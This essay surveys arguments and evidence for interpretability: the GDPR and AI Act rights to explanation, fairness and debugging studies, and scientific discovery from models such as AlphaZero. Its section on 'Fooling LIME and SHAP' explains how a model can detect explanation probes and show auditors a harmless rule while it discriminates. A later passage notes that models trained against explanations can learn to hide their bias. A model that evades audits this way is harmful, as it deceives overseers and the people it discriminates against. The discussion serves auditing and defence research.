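Wachter and colleagues distinguished explaining a system from explaining a decision. For example, before scoring anyone, a credit-scoring company can tell people what kinds of data its system considers and what lenders do with the scores. After scoring an applicant, it can also tell her which of her data it used and how much weight each item had. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR gives people a right only to the general explanation of the system, which they called a "right to be informed".

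They had considered three possible sources for a right to have individual decisions explained:

- **Article 22 and Recital 71.** Only the recital mentions an explanation, and it isn't binding. An earlier draft of the law had included the right, so legislators appeared to have left it out on purpose.
- **Articles 13 and 14.** These are duties to notify people. If a company explains its system before making a decision, it can't include the reasons for that decision, because they don't exist yet.
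- **Article 15.** People can use this article after a decision too. But the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced had contained a right of access as well, and from the way courts and governments had applied it, they concluded that the new right would cover only how the system works in general.

They added that even if Recital 71 were binding, it would apply only to the narrow range of decisions in Article 22. They worried that the GDPR would be "toothless" and proposed changes to strengthen it, and they did not oppose explanations themselves.

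Selbst and Powles read the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a right to explanation, whether or not anyone called it that. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and that it should let her do something, such as contest the decision. At the least, she should learn enough to tell whether she has a legal claim for discrimination. They didn't want the law to prescribe one form of explanation, such as a list of the main factors, because that might prevent beneficial uses of neural networks that companies could explain in some other way.

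They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the model, together with an applicant's data, would also explain her result. This is true, but I don't think it settles much, because neither side believed that the GDPR required a complete explanation, and nobody could have given one for a large neural network. A partial explanation can leave an individual case unexplained. If a bank says that income matters most on average, an applicant with a high income still won't know why the bank refused her.

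Their argument from purpose was better. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain decisions, which is little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for the decision. They also predicted that the first company to defend itself in court over these provisions would cite the title of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's paper.

### The Court of Justice decides

The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. It argued in the Austrian courts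 that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. They reasoned mainly from the article's purpose, which is to let people use their rights to give their view and contest the decision. People can't do this properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The judges also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had thought a recital should be used.

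Wachter and colleagues' conclusion about individual decisions therefore no longer holds, although they were right that Article 22 doesn't list an explanation among its safeguards. The IWBBIO organisers turned out to be right that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, though they had little basis for saying so in 2018. They were wrong about the type of law, the date and the decisions it covers.

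The judgment also set out what a company must disclose. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language. Sending a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But a company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

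The judges suggested that, for this kind of profiling, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the rejected loan example in the previous section.

### What this requires of interpretability research

Dun & Bradstreet's problem seems to have been secrecy. The expert asked for a formula and for the ranges within which each factor was assigned the same value, which sounds like a conventional scoring system that the company's staff could have explained. Much of the work that the GDPR requires may likewise call for clear writing and some willingness to disclose, with little for interpretability researchers to add.

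Even a company that uses a neural network may not need to know how it works. Suppose a phone operator accepts customers who score at least 50, and a customer with an income of €20,000 scores 44. The operator can run the model again with higher incomes and the rest of her data unchanged. If her score reaches 50 at €23,000, the operator can tell her, without examining the network's weights, that she would have got the contract with €3,000 more income.

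Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended such explanations with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that any attempt to give people insight into a model's internal logic would face legal and technical barriers, beginning with the lack of a binding right to explanation. The Court has since recognised such a right, but it also accepted that counterfactual explanations might satisfy the law.

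So Tosi and colleagues' warning in 2017 was too strong. The GDPR doesn't seem to threaten every model that people can't interpret, because a company can look for counterfactuals in any model that it can run. On this reading, the law mainly supports research on post-hoc explanation, and gives companies little reason to switch to models that people can interpret and even less to fund mechanistic interpretability. A complete reverse-engineered account of a network would fail the Court's test because it would be the kind of step-by-step description that the judges ruled out, so someone would still have to write a summary that a customer could follow.

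A counterfactual may not be enough, though. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether one would be enough for CK, and even a true counterfactual can leave out what the customer most needs to know. The woman who needed €3,000 more might also have been accepted with a different postcode, or if she had been a man, but the operator would prefer to mention her income. She would then not know that she might have a claim for discrimination, which Selbst and Powles thought an explanation should at least reveal. Finding every change that would have altered the result is harder than finding one, and better methods would help.

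The words "actually applied" could matter too. If a post-hoc method explains a simple but poor imitation of the model, the company has described a procedure it didn't use, and a court could reasonably object. This gives researchers a legal reason to check that explanations are faithful to the model, not just that users are satisfied with them. It is a good argument for interpretability research, though narrower than the one the 2017 and 2018 organisers made.

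According to one paragraph of the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), restates this requirement but adds "and how they have been used", which is much harder to explain for a neural network. But the press release isn't binding, and the phrase may only summarize what the judges required elsewhere.

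### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since written a right to explanation, under that name, into Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. The article applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

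Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. An employer who reads a program's ranking of job applicants and then chooses for herself may owe an explanation to those she rejects. But Article 86 covers only the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, with an exception for critical infrastructure. Medical devices mostly come under a separate annex for regulated products, so the doctors who appear so often in arguments for interpretability are again largely outside the right.

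It is hard to say when the right takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the main requirements for those systems, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The postponement doesn't include Article 86, so formally the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and until the classification rules apply, it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as one. People will probably be unable to rely on the right before December 2027.

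Many people may have to wait longer for an explanation, because the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in use when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe them one under the GDPR. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

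Article 86 seems to require even less of interpretability methods than the GDPR does. It covers the system's role in a procedure and the decision itself, and an employer can describe both without knowing how the model works. She could say that the program ranked an applicant 40th, that she interviewed the top ten, and that she never overrules the ranking. The applicant would learn that the program in effect rejected him, but not why it ranked him 40th. If the ranking determined the outcome, the reasons for it are arguably among the "main elements" of the decision, and the employer would then need some way to explain the model. If she had weighed the ranking against references and a test, she could probably say much less about it.

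### When the legal argument faded

The claims became more cautious between 2018 and 2019, when the wording changed from "mandates" to "suggests". Wachter and colleagues' paper had been in print for two years by then, and anyone who looked into the subject would have found that the right was disputed. The GDPR had also come into application, so the 2019 organisers could no longer present it as an approaching threat.

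Three calls are too few to show when, or whether, workshop organisers stopped using the GDPR to argue for interpretability. By 2023 the organisers of XAI in Action mentioned law as a field where explanations might be useful, which does not imply a legal duty to provide them. But other organisers may have kept citing the GDPR, particularly in Europe. If they did stop, they stopped too early, because the legal case for explanations was much stronger after the 2025 judgment than when Tosi and colleagues wrote that the GDPR had "in fact" settled the matter.

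## Fairness and debugging: finding what a model does wrong

A legal right to an explanation helps people after a decision has gone against them. Workshop organisers have also argued that developers and auditors could use interpretability earlier, to find out whether a model discriminates or has learned something silly. The fairness and debugging arguments both assume that models have faults that don't show up in their accuracy scores.

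A high test score can hide a model's faults. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past applicants, 100 of them from a minority, and the model gets 950 right. If 40 of its 50 mistakes concern minority applicants, the model is wrong about 40% of them and about 1% of everyone else, but its score is still 95%. Shortcuts are harder to notice. If a hospital stamps a tag on the X-rays of its sickest patients, a model can learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones, and it will do well in any test that uses X-rays from the same hospital.

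The bank could find its problem by measuring the model's accuracy for each group separately, without understanding how the model works. So explanations have to reveal faults that simpler checks miss, or reveal the same faults with less effort.

### Discrimination and the FAT/ML calls

Researchers worried about discrimination had their own workshop, FAT/ML, which began at NIPS in 2014, two years before WHI. In its abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers cited a White House report on big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody meant them to. They asked how to design "expressive yet easily interpretable classifiers" and whether there were practical ways to test existing classifiers for compliance with a policy.

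FAT/ML's 2015 call survives as a copy on a Slovenian blog, *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). It lists questions about how to represent the way a model reached a result, but gives no reason for asking them. The organisers gave one in the 2016 call, reporting "increasing alarm" that complex models might reduce the justification for important decisions to "the algorithm made me do it". If an official can't say why she refused someone parole, it is hard to hold her responsible for the refusal.

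By 2018 this line was gone. The organisers of that year's FAT/ML, held alongside ICML in Stockholm, wrote that policymakers feared discrimination and that, "concurrently", people were concerned that complexity limits the use of models in areas such as loan approval. They invited work on measuring and mitigating bias, auditing models, and making models more interpretable. A reader would infer from this text that interpretability matters because people are reluctant to use complicated models for important decisions, which is close to the argument from trust. The organisers didn't write that interpretability helps to expose bias, though they probably believed it, since they put the two subjects in one workshop.

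Under "Accountability", the 2016 and 2018 calls both include the question "Can we achieve accountability without transparency?", which leaves open whether interpretability is necessary. An auditor could, for example, send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race and count how often the decisions differ. This wouldn't require seeing the model, so the lender could keep its trade secrets. But the auditor has to decide what to vary, and a model that ignores race may still use postcodes as a proxy for it. Someone reading the model's internal rules would also have to realise that postcodes were standing in for race.

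In 2019 the organisers of ACM FAT*, a conference on the same subjects, asked for studies of how effective transparency techniques are in "promoting goals of fairness and accountability", so they evidently considered the question open.

### Two workshops on debugging

*Debugging Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 ICLR workshop, did present interpretability as a way to find a model's mistakes. Its organisers, Adebayo and colleagues, wrote that "certain safety challenges" limit the use of models that help decide who gets a job, bail, parole or a loan. The main challenge was to find and correct "systematic patterns of mistakes" before deployment. They noted that software engineers have tools for debugging programs and proving them correct, while machine learning had nothing equivalent. They cited interpretable models as one proposed way to detect misclassifications and biases in data, and the version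 of the call sent to a mailing list, ICLR's *CFP*, lists "Debugging via interpretability" as its first topic.

"Safety" here includes avoiding unjust bail decisions, much as "safely used" in the 2017 WHI abstract included avoiding bad treatments. The call discusses only the mistakes of single applications, even though OpenAI sponsored the meeting and one organiser, Jacob Steinhardt, worked at OpenAI and at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded research on risks from advanced AI.

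The organisers treated discrimination as a kind of bug, asking what developers can learn about debugging "different types of biases, including discrimination". Deborah Raji gave an invited talk on debugging discriminatory systems. The organisers also included Cynthia Rudin, who rejected the premise that black-box models should be debugged. The programme on the ICLR workshop's site lists her talk as "Don't debug your black box, replace it".

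A NeurIPS workshop in December 2021, *eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, narrowed the subject to explanations as debugging tools. The organisers complained in the abstract that developers work by trial and error, relying on overall scores and outdated tests that give little idea of what a model can do or how useful it is. They added that experts in healthcare and justice need to validate models before deployment. The intended user was now a developer who already knows the model well, rather than the doctor or judge of the WHI abstract. This change answers one complaint about the trust argument, that it overlooked the person inspecting the model.

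These organisers were also openly unsure whether the tools worked. La Rosa (2021), in *[CFP] NeurIPS workshop on eXplainable AI approaches for debugging and diagnosis*, asked how researchers can assess explanations' "effectiveness for debugging purposes" and invited work on the limits of current approaches. The workshop's site, XAI4Debugging, listed Julius Adebayo, the first-named organiser of the 2019 workshop, as an invited speaker. His subject was how hard it is to use post-hoc explanations to detect that a model relies on a misleading signal.

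### Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from incompleteness

Neither workshop gave a reason why developers would need explanations when they could write more tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim had offered one in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Besides accurate predictions, people want qualities such as safety and fairness, which they often can't specify completely. Nobody can list every test a self-driving car ought to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers therefore can't train a system to meet the full requirement or measure whether it does. But if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning is sound.

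Doshi-Velez and Kim called the underlying problem "incompleteness" and distinguished it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain their estimate of a missile's position is, but they have no basis for such a calculation when the problem statement leaves something out.

On this view, unfairness, bugs and badly chosen objectives all come from a gap between what people want and what they managed to write down. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to program, or may protect certain groups but overlook a bias it hadn't considered. A developer can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Designers may also give a system a proxy for their real goal. For example, a clinical system designed to control cholesterol could do exactly that and still be a poor system, because it doesn't consider whether patients will keep taking the treatment.

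The argument also implies that interpretability is often unnecessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that nobody needs to explain, because mistakes don't matter much or because people have studied the problem thoroughly. They added that rigorous work had flourished without interpretability where researchers had formalised fairness or privacy. An auditor who can define the discrimination she is looking for can measure it. If the argument is right, explanations are therefore useful mainly for finding faults that nobody thought to define.

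Researchers can therefore test the argument by planting a fault in a model, giving people explanations without telling them what to look for, and seeing whether they find the fault. Kim co-wrote three of the main studies of whether explanations are good enough to find faults, each with Adebayo as first author.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

The first study concerned heat maps, also called saliency maps. Many methods make them from gradients, which measure how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop, a popular variant, discards negative values as the calculation passes back through the network, and its maps look crisper.

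Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a saliency map can't help debug a model if it would look the same for a different model. They ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map ought to change. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has not learned what digits or clothes look like, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

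Plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop and a hybrid, Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after several layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. A developer looking only at the picture could easily have concluded that the network was responding to the bird.

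Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, at the NeurIPS debugging workshop, that the choice of pictures might explain why trained and random networks produce similar maps. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random one may well highlight it too, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network.

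They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, a network was given two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to classify the one from a particular group of five classes. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they published, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test it had failed before.

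This is a good defence of Guided Backprop against the charge that it never depends on the model. It helps a developer less, because she has to use the method on her own task and may not know whether the maps change on that task. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the checks may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and that researchers should compare methods on particular tasks. They didn't claim to have shown that Guided Backprop is useful for debugging. Researchers still use the checks. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, they randomised their own model to show that its maps reflect what it learned.

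### Planted faults

The best-known success of explanations as debugging tools came in 2016, when researchers used LIME, a post-hoc method, to show that a network that appeared to distinguish wolves from other animals relied on snow. But the researchers already knew about the snow, and a developer with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know of such a flaw in advance.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug and checked which ones explanations reveal. One bug was a misleading background. They pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The heat maps highlighted the background. Their similarity to the map expected from a network that used only the background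 was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

Wrong labels were harder to find. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and compared the maps for a wrongly labelled picture with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a developer looking at them would have had little chance of spotting the mistake.

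They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising animals. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With the three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. People were suspicious of the second model, and most said the maps hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see its predictions were wrong, which they could have done without the heat maps.

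In these tests the planted background filled most of the picture. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) came closer to the case that matters for Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

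The researchers added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to pictures that it had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the class with the signal, they counted the network as faulty, and if fewer than 10% switched for any signal, they counted it as normal. They tested three kinds of explanation:

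- heat maps
- concept activation, in which the user names a concept, such as "tag", and the method measures how far the prediction depends on it
- rankings of the training pictures that most influenced an answer

When the researchers knew about a tag and looked at pictures that contained it, heat maps from the faulty networks generally highlighted it, but so did heat maps from normal networks. For photographs of dogs, the plain gradient method's maps scored 0.71 against the ideal map of a tag when the network relied on the tag, and 0.76 when it ignored the tag. An engineer who used these maps would have wrongly concluded that a normal network relied on the tag. On pictures without the tag, which are all that an unsuspecting engineer might look at, the explanations didn't reliably distinguish faulty networks from normal ones. None of the methods worked well on the blur, even when the researchers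 knew it was there.

The paper also includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned some of them about possible misleading signals and told the others nothing. These are the median ratings for a model that relied on such a signal, where 5 means "definitely" recommend it:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
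| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used concept activation rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanations can confirm a visible fault the user already suspects, but are unreliable for discovering one.

The median ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations than that conclusion suggests. Among people given no warning, those who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. One could argue that a one-point drop is enough to make a careful company investigate. But people who saw influential training pictures gave both models a 3, so that type of explanation seems to have made them uneasy about both models.

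Confirming a suspicion is also useful. Hospitals now know that models pick up on tags and scanner types, so an engineer could check a model for these and other known problems. But she could do this by adding the tag to other pictures and seeing whether the answers change, which is how the researchers established the truth in the first place. That test doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it is more trustworthy than a heat map.

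Rudin's proposal to replace black boxes works better here. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could spot the faulty rule about asthma without suspecting it beforehand. This is the kind of discovery that Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. But it is only one case, and the apartment experiments show that people can read a model and still overlook its mistakes. Rudin's proposal also isn't much help with X-rays, because a readable rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor.

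### Hiding discrimination from an auditor

To the models' users, the planted faults were accidents. But a company that profits from a discriminatory model might also try to hide the discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether it could. One co-author, Himabindu Lakkaraju, had helped organise the ICLR debugging workshop that year.

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular post-hoc methods for data in tables, such as loan applications. To explain one decision, they make many altered copies of the application, run the model on each copy, and work out which changes affected the answer. The copies often look unlike real applications because they may combine details that no real person has. A dishonest company can therefore build a model that detects the copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while discriminating against real applicants.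 The explanation then describes the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues tried this on records of criminal defendants in Florida, data on crime in American communities, and German credit applications. They started with models that decided purely by race or, for credit, by gender. After the change, LIME and SHAP both usually ranked a harmless feature as the most important, though LIME was easier to fool.

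This result is a serious problem for the fairness argument, because an auditor checking for discrimination can't assume that the company is honest. Some researchers have tried to make the methods harder to deceive; *SHLIME* (2025), for example, proposes a defence against this attack. The result doesn't weaken the case for debugging, though, because developers who debug their own models have no reason to fool themselves.

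An auditor can detect the discrimination more simply by comparing the disguised model's decisions on real defendants by race. The difference will be obvious because the model still discriminates against real people, which is what the disguise is meant to hide. In this case, accountability without transparency, which the FAT/ML organisers had asked about, works better than the explanation.

### Explanations and biased hate-speech filters

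Until recently, most studies of explanations and fairness looked at a few methods and reported few numbers. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of post-hoc explanation on models that detect hate speech, using two collections of online comments. Some were older language models they had trained for the task, and others were small chat models.

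The researchers measured bias by swapping the word for one group with the word for another. If a model gives a comment about black people an 80% probability of being toxic, and 72% when "white" replaces "black", the model's unfairness on that comment is 8 percentage points. An explanation assigns each word a score for how much it contributed to the model's answer. The researchers checked whether the word for the group had a high score in the comments where the swap changed the probability a lot.

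The better explanation methods did identify the more biased predictions. One of the best was occlusion, which removes a word and records how the answer changes. In a test with 4,000 predictions about race, the researchers used another good method, based on gradients, to flag the half in which the group's name mattered most. The average unfairness was 5.02 points for the flagged predictions and 0.09 for the rest. They also asked language models to judge which predictions relied on stereotypes. One small model, Qwen3-4B, flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and those were less biased on average than the rest. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better, with averages of 4.42 points for flagged predictions and 2.35 for the others, but it was still much less accurate than the gradient-based method at separating biased predictions from the rest.

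This is the best evidence so far that explanations can expose bias, and it counts against any general claim that they are useless for fairness. But the researchers could check the explanations only because they had another way to measure the bias, which a developer could use instead. Wang and colleagues tested this direct approach when they tried to pick the fairest of several models. Swapping words in a few hundred comments predicted which model would be fairest on new comments more reliably than any explanation did, and often took less computation. They advise against using explanations to choose between models.

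Explanations were more useful for repairing a model. In 2021 the organisers of an ICML workshop on explainable AI had called using explanations to improve a network's performance "a bottleneck". Wang and colleagues used them to improve its fairness, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term is the ordinary error on the task. The second term grows when the explanation gives a lot of weight to words that name a group, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. Models trained this way were usually fairer by several measures, with little or no loss of accuracy.

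An alternative is to add swapped copies of comments to the training data. For race, this cut the average unfairness of one model, BERT, from 3.17 points to 0.50. But it widened the gap between groups in how often the model missed toxic comments, from about 10 points to 18. The explanation penalty consistently reduced that gap, and combining the two kinds of method worked better than either alone.

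The penalty might have taught models only to hide their bias from explanations, as Slack and colleagues' models were designed to do. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the result depends on the explanation method. Explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which these models combine information from different words, became much worse at revealing bias after training, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Occlusion and most of the better gradient methods still worked. The researchers warn that someone deliberately trying to fool these methods might still succeed.

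In all of these experiments, the researchers began with a list of words for race, gender and religion, and used explanations to see how much a model relied on them. If a model marked down text for using a dialect, or a phrase common in one community, this procedure would miss it until someone thought to add those words to the list.

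## Science: learning from models and learning about them

Some workshop organisers were more interested in what a model might have learned that people didn't yet know than in debugging it. If a network could forecast earthquakes better than geologists can, it would presumably have found a pattern in the data that geologists would like to understand. Other researchers want to know how networks work for its own sake, much as a biologist might want to know how bees navigate.

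Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call both of these scientific discovery but distinguish between them. Finding out how a model computes its answer is the goal for someone who studies networks, but only an intermediate step for the geologist, because the model's method may have little to do with how earthquakes occur. Workshop organisers often did not distinguish between the two aims.

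### The crime example

In the abstract for their December 2016 NIPS workshop, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, Wilson, Kim and Herlands imagined a complex model that makes long-range crime predictions. People could interpret its structure to learn what drives crime and design better public policy. The organisers added that if the model worked by tracking how the geometry of crime clusters affects later crime, its developers could use this knowledge to build a better one. They wanted methods that provide "new fundamental insights into the data", and they didn't mention any harm that interpretability would prevent.

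Lipton's example of police forecasts suggests that understanding crime data doesn't always mean understanding crime. Suppose the model predicts burglaries wherever burglaries were recorded the month before. Burglars may return to the same streets, or police may return there and record more of what they find. Either would produce the same clusters in the data, so a policymaker who understood the model perfectly still wouldn't know which was happening.

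For the 2017 symposium, Wilson and colleagues kept the crime example almost word for word and added the self-driving car, linking the two with "Similarly". The examples serve different purposes, however. The crime researcher wants to know what the model has found, hoping it is right. The car's engineer worries that the model is sometimes wrong and wants to know when, so that example belongs with debugging. "Safe AI" and AI ethics, which the 2016 abstract hadn't mentioned, were now listed with automatic scientific discovery among the areas that would benefit. In the announcement Wilson sent to a statistics blog, Wilson and colleagues conceded that predictions "on their own produce insights", and invited papers arguing against interpretability as well as for it.

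The organisers of another NIPS workshop that week, *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), conceded much less. They wrote that scientists must understand a trained model in detail before they can build meaningful hypotheses from it. They also wanted to verify that the model had learned something meaningful, such as a known physical law. Otherwise, they wrote, "even the best predictor is of no use for scientific purposes". This is too strong, because biologists can use a predicted protein structure to plan an experiment without knowing how the network arrived at it. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) accept that models of protein folding and the weather have shown how much AI can do for science, even though they think such models explain nothing.

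### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Kim, who co-organised the 2016 workshop, later helped to run an unusually direct test of whether people can learn from what a model has found. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many familiar human concepts can be recovered from its network. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to find the unfamiliar ones.

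AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers took a line of play that the search chose and one that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations at each step. They then looked for a direction in the space of activations along which the chosen line always scores at least as high as the rejected one:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

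Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the chosen and rejected lines, and $v$ is the concept. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ keeps most of them at zero, which makes the concept simpler. As written, a $v$ of all zeros would satisfy the inequality, so presumably the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. For things AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

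Most of the concepts this produced were useless or already known. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the activation patterns produced by human games, and separately from those produced by AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer fit, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

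The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each attempted puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
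| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put the bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. If the pawn were still on its starting square, White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

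The study is very small, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They tested 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern imply one of at least 0.3. The gain may still be significant with the larger figure.

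A more serious problem is that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players this good look for strange moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this. The researchers made this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. They didn't make it with people, probably because the four world champions had little time.

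It is also unclear how much of the teaching depended on interpretability. The researchers used their method to choose and group the puzzles, but the players learned from AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers admit they can't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Chess players had already picked up ideas from AlphaZero's games without looking inside the network. Still, the study is decent evidence that a network can contain knowledge that the best human experts lack but can partly learn.

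Chess was a favourable case for learning from a model. AlphaZero learned from only the rules of the game, so it didn't depend on patchy records. Its ideas are also easier to check than a theory of crime, because anyone who doubts one can play on and see who wins.

### Accurate predictions without the right law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a network on planetary motion, where the right answer has been known since Newton. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around their suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

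They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

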